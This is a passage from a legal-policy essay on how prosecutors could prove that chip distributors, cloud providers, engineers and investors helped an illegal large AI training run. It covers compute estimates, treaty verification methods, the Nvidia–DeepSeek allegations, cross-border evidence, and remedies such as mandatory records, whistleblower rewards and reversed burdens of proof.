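Prosecutors can make a separate estimate of the computation used from the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations. If this figure matched the one from the chip-hours, the defence would have trouble dismissing the match as a coincidence. Prosecutors would need a search warrant or a cooperative employee to make this estimate, because the developer holds the model and the data records.

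A defence lawyer would focus on the last two rows of the table. To rule out a chatbot or several smaller models, prosecutors would need logs showing which machines ran which jobs, and the copies of the model that developers save during training. Developers often train a finished model further for a new purpose, and if the statute is vague, even complete logs might not settle whether that is one run or two.

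### What verification research can add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews to describe six ways states could check whether chips are being used in line with an AI treaty. The methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Chips could log their own activity. Separate devices could intercept the data that chips exchange, or measure electricity use while trusted machines repeat part of the claimed training to see whether the results match. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

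They conclude that states could *eventually* verify compliance in these ways. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and states will probably be able to circumvent the hardware methods until research has advanced a good deal. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

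Some of these methods suit a treaty inspection better than a criminal trial. Repeating part of a training run requires the code, the data and saved copies of the model, so it works best when a developer has declared the run and wants to prove that it was lawful. Electricity readings could show that an uncooperative developer had done more computing than it declared, but they would not identify the model. Baker and colleagues note that treaty partners can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But an American jury is not allowed to treat a defendant's silence at trial as evidence of guilt. A legislature could achieve part of the same effect by making it an offence to refuse an inspection.

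Logs made during training would be more useful in court than measurements taken afterwards. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a trace of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account. A matching trace could link a particular chip to a particular model, but only if the chip had this feature before the run began.

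Even a perfect record of the workload would not establish who was to blame for it. Treaty inspectors want to know whether a state complied, so it may not matter to them whether the cloud provider or its customer chose the workload, but it matters a great deal at a trial. Cloud contracts commonly make the provider responsible for securing the machines and the customer responsible for what it runs on them. A court could treat such a clause as evidence of who controlled the run, but the two companies cannot settle criminal guilt by contract. Records of who set up the job, who had access to it, and whose engineers restarted it when it failed would be better evidence.

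### Whether the help went into that run

A distributor's records usually show which chips it sold, their serial numbers and where it sent them, but not what happened to them after delivery. To connect the chips to the prohibited run, investigators would need the developer's inventory to identify the machine holding each chip, and the job logs to identify the machines that trained the model. Warranty claims could fill some gaps, because a chip that fails during training may go back to the supplier with its serial number and an error report.

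The distributor's obvious defence is that the developer had other chips. If the developer owned 30,000 chips and used 10,000 for the illegal run, the distributor could say that the 10,000 it supplied were running the chatbot. This would be a serious obstacle to an ordinary accessory charge. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with Gerhard Peters, because they could not show that gas from his deliveries had killed anyone. A facilitation offence could avoid the problem, because the prosecutor would not have to show which chips were used for the illegal run.

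Prosecutors can sometimes use arithmetic in place of missing logs. In the running example, neither supplier's share was enough by itself to pass the limit, so proof that the run passed it also proves that both suppliers contributed.

The engineer's contribution is the easiest to prove, because computer systems normally record who started and restarted a job, though his lawyer might argue that colleagues also used his login. The investor's contribution is harder to prove, because his money was mixed with everybody else's in one account. Prosecutors would have to show that he paid for this run specifically, or that the developer could not have afforded it without him.

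### What the helper knew at the time

Suppose a cloud provider supplies half the capacity for the run of 10^25 operations. It rents out 5,000 chips for 29 days, bills for about 3.5 million chip-hours and performs 5 × 10^24 operations. Its records would look the same if the customer had done a complete, lawful run at half the limit. The provider might notice heavy, regular traffic between its servers and another site, but it could not work out from the amount of traffic how many chips were running there.

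The American export rule of November 2026 deals with a similar problem by adding up capacity. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This works well when one company operates all the sites. If two unrelated companies each host half the work, neither can calculate the total without information from the other or from the customer.

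The same rule depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transaction, and a criminal court would similarly consider what a supplier knew when it helped. Prosecutors would therefore need dated evidence, such as an email about the customer's second site, a questionnaire or a support request. By the time of the trial, everyone in court would know that the run was illegal, and an account manager's old joke about a customer "building God" might look like an admission that the supplier knew. The defence would have to remind the jury that salespeople say such things about lawful customers too.

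### When the ban depends on what the model can do

Under a ban on superintelligence, suppliers do most or all of their work before anyone knows what the model can do, so the knowledge a prosecutor would attribute to them is a forecast of its capabilities.

Developers can forecast some results of training well. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also says that some abilities remained hard to predict. A chip distributor has no small test runs to extrapolate from and would have to rely on whatever the developer told it.

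Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows that his conduct will cause a result only if he is practically certain that it will. A distributor that sees a 30 per cent chance that its customer will build superintelligence is far from practically certain, although it might be reckless. Under German law, the distributor could have conditional intent if it accepted that possibility, but the neutral-acts test would probably protect an ordinary seller.

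Legislators could avoid the forecast by making it a crime to train a model *for the purpose* of creating superintelligence. The developer's purpose exists from the beginning, and it may well appear in a presentation to investors. But this would punish a boastful start-up with no chance of success while sparing a more capable developer that was careful about what it wrote down.

Another option is to require tests at fixed points during training and make the developer send the results to its cloud provider. If the model failed a test and the provider kept the service running, it would be doing so with knowledge of the failure. This would not help in a case against the distributor, which delivered its chips months earlier.

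### Nvidia's technical support for DeepSeek

A plausible allegation of help can still be far from a criminal case, as a dispute about Nvidia shows. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary on 28 January, the House Select Committee on China (2026) alleged that Nvidia had given extensive technical support to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose models the Chinese military later adopted. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, based the allegation on documents that Nvidia had handed over.

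Nvidia replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips" for its military and that it would make no sense for the military to depend on American technology, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military*. In this reply, Nvidia disputed that the military needs its products but neither confirmed nor denied providing the technical support.

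The letter asked for clearer restrictions on sales of the H200 chip and rules on using Chinese models in the United States. It did not accuse Nvidia of a crime. But suppose a ban on large training runs had applied to DeepSeek in 2024, the year the documents cover, and a prosecutor wanted to charge Nvidia with helping to break it.

The prosecutor would first need to show that the training run was illegal. According to an Nvidia record quoted in the letter, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China and sold there until the United States restricted them in 2023. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run used about 4 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's technical report says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24. The two estimates are fairly close.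 Both are far below the limit in the Sanders bill but above the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Both estimates rely on numbers that DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek also says in its report that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. A prosecutor would want the original logs, which are presumably in China.

The evidence of Nvidia's contribution is weaker than it first appears. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 uses the same phrase to describe DeepSeek's own work, and it also contains the sentence about 2.788 million hours. Nvidia's employees may simply have been repeating DeepSeek's account of its success. To prove that Nvidia made a difference, a prosecutor would need the messages between the two companies'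 engineers, the code that Nvidia's staff changed, and measurements of training speed before and after.

Help with efficiency is also hard to cover with a compute threshold. Engineers who show a developer how to get the same abilities from fewer operations make it easier to build a powerful model while keeping the run further below the limit.

Nvidia's knowledge would be the hardest thing to prove. Moolenaar's own letter says that DeepSeek then appeared to be a civilian research lab, that it was not on any American blacklist, and that nothing in the public record marked it as a military contractor. Nvidia's lawyers could read those statements to the jury. The reports of military use cited in the letter date from 2025, so they cannot show what Nvidia's staff knew when they helped DeepSeek in 2024. They would matter if Nvidia had kept helping after reading them.

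Moolenaar concludes more broadly that selling chips to supposedly civilian customers in China will "inevitably" lead to military use. This may be a good reason to restrict the sales, but it is poor evidence against a particular seller, because it would imply that every company that sold chips to China had the same guilty knowledge. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Smith & Wesson*, where the gun makers knew only that some dealers broke the law.

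The House Select Committee on China returned to Nvidia in December 2026, when it and the House Foreign Affairs Committee interviewed the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter. In a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), the select committee's chairman complained that Teter could not answer questions about a suspected smuggling ring and that Nvidia seemed "unable - or unwilling" to find out basic facts about its customers. The release gives only one side's account. The difference between unable and unwilling could be decisive in a criminal court, because a company that is unwilling to find out may be wilfully blind, while one that is unable to is at most careless.

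### Evidence abroad, trade secrets and expert witnesses

Much of the evidence about a training run is likely to be in another country. Prosecutors normally have to ask that country's government for it under a mutual legal assistance treaty. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Many treaties also let a government refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, so a country without a similar ban could withhold the evidence.

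Prosecutors have faster ways to get data from cloud providers. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data that they control, even if they store it abroad. Since August 2026 an EU regulation has let prosecutors in one member state send orders directly to a provider in another, which normally has ten days to respond. Under the regulation, prosecutors can order the contents of stored files only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison, so a ban enforced only by administrative fines would not qualify. Neither law is much use against a Chinese company, because China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

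Cross-border investigations can take years. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Megaspeed says that it obeys the law. Chakraborty's *Jensen Huang-Alice Huang affair* reports that Singapore's police and customs opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, and that nobody had faced charges by mid-November 2026. These investigators have to find out who bought the servers and where they went. In a case about training, investigators would also have to find out what the servers computed.

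A developer's code and model are hard to use as evidence in court, because they may be trade secrets worth billions of dollars and a government may think them too dangerous to copy. American judges can let only the lawyers and their experts see such material, but the defence must have a fair chance to test it. A supplier on trial may also struggle to defend itself, because the records most likely to clear it belong to the developer, whose managers may refuse to testify because they face charges themselves. In the Khan case, the Swiss judge counted missing files in the accused contractor's favour, but a court that did the same for AI suppliers would acquit some guilty ones.

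Expert witnesses would have to explain the logs to a jury. American federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to use, and under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) they may ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. Evidence from a method that identifies training from electricity readings would be hard to get admitted today, because many of the proposed tools are untested. It would be easier to admit testimony from an expert who multiplied chip-hours by a measured speed to estimate total computation. Many of the people best qualified to testify work for AI companies that compete with the accused or buy from it.

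Courts have good reason to be careful with computer records. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. More than 900 British sub-postmasters were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, a faulty accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024. Cloud billing systems have had more outside scrutiny than Horizon, but an accused provider or developer should still be able to examine the metering systems.

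### Making the case easier to prove

#### Records and reports

The least controversial remedy is to make companies keep records before anyone suspects them. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation they used and how long training took, with exceptions for some open models. An AI ban could require the same of developers and make operators of large clusters keep their job logs for several years. If the logs were missing, a prosecutor could charge the company with failing to keep them without having to prove what had run on its chips.

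Such a duty must apply to the whole industry. The US Supreme Court held in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) that the right against self-incrimination does not protect business records that a regulatory law requires people to keep. But in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) it let a gambler refuse to register for a gambling tax, because registration was aimed at people the government already suspected of crime. A duty for everyone who runs 10,000 chips would resemble the one in *Shapiro*, while a duty to register illegal training runs would resemble the one in *Marchetti*.

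The November 2026 export rule gives suppliers a reason to keep records to protect themselves. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to ask customers whether they will train models, and lenders to examine export risks before lending. If investors followed similar advice, a prosecutor would have a much better record of what the investors knew when they invested.

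Mandatory reports give a regulator some of this information while there is still time to act. According to the National Law Review, the monthly reports under the November rule must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. They don't cover what the chips will compute, so they would help prove who supplied the capacity but not what the customer did with it.

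The Chip Security Act, a pending American bill, would provide more information about where exported chips are. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Industry executives told the Hindustan Times that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals. They have an interest in saying so, but foreign customers could reasonably dislike buying hardware that reports its location to Washington.

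Reporting duties do not conflict with the presumption of innocence as long as prosecutors must prove that the company broke them. The company also needs fair warning of the duty. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nothing showed that she knew or probably should have known that she had to. A large cloud provider would be unlikely to argue this successfully, but a university that had just bought its first cluster might be able to.

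#### Rewards for whistleblowers

A company insider could supply evidence that meters don't record. The engineer in the running example knows the size of the run, how he divided it between the two sites, and perhaps what his manager told the suppliers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI regulator would need a different formula, because an offence punished mainly with prison might produce no money to share.

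Rewards can go to people who took part in the crime. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had helped rich Americans hide money in Switzerland, went to prison for his role and in 2012 received $104 million from the US tax authority for exposing the scheme. Without insiders like him, investigators might never have learned how the scheme worked, though many people found the reward distasteful. The defence can tell the jury about a witness's reward, so a careful prosecutor would look for logs that confirm the witness's story.

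Existing whistleblower protections leave out many of the people who help with a run. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers, but it pays no rewards and does not cover a distributor's sales staff. Federal law, however, protects people who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime. A new programme could extend protection to suppliers' employees and keep their reports confidential. Confidentiality would also reduce the harm to a lawful developer if a report turned out to be wrong.

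#### Negligence offences

The legislature could make it an offence to help a prohibited run through negligence, as Germany and Switzerland do in their weapons laws, so that prosecutors would not have to prove that the supplier knew about the run. This formally preserves the presumption of innocence, because prosecutors would still have to prove that a careful supplier would have noticed. But they would also still have to prove that a prohibited run took place and that the accused's chips were part of it, and a negligence offence doesn't make either easier to prove.

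It would also discourage lawful business more than the other remedies discussed so far. A distributor that could go to prison for missing a warning sign might refuse start-ups, foreign researchers and anyone with an unusual order, and sell only to companies it already knew. Jurors who know the run was illegal may think the warning signs were more obvious than they were. A fine would be easier to defend than prison, especially if the law specified which checks were enough. A supplier that had asked for the customer's licence and a signed statement of the run's size could then sell without worrying about how a jury might later view the customer.

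#### Reversed burdens of proof

The most drastic remedy is to make the accused prove their innocence on some point. A statute might presume, for example, that anyone who supplied more than a certain amount of computation knew how the customer was using it.

American courts would probably reject that presumption in a criminal case. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let jurors presume that a person with marijuana knew it was illegally imported, because the government had not shown that most people who had the drug knew where it came from. Most companies that rent out 5,000 chips do not know that their customer is carrying out an illegal run, so the AI presumption would be even weaker.

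European law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights allowed a presumption against a man who had collected a trunk of cannabis at a Paris airport, because the French courts had considered his explanation and kept the presumption within reasonable limits. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords cautiously read a British drugs statute as requiring the accused only to raise evidence that he did not know what he was carrying, after which the prosecutor had to disprove his claim. A similar rule for AI suppliers would require a provider to explain why it had asked no questions about a very large order, but the jury could not convict it merely because they were unsure whether to believe the explanation.

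Under Britain's Bribery Act, if someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win business for it, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This burden of proof is easier to justify for a company that chooses and supervises the people who act for it than for a cloud provider, which has far less control over its customers.

A reversed burden of proof would be fairest for the licence itself. English courts have long required a person accused of doing something without a licence, such as selling alcohol, to prove that he had one. He can do so with a single document, whereas the prosecutor would have to prove that no such document existed. An AI statute could put the same burden on the developer. A supplier could be asked to produce the copy of the licence it saw before the sale, but if it had none, the prosecutor should still have to prove that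 the supplier knew the run was illegal.
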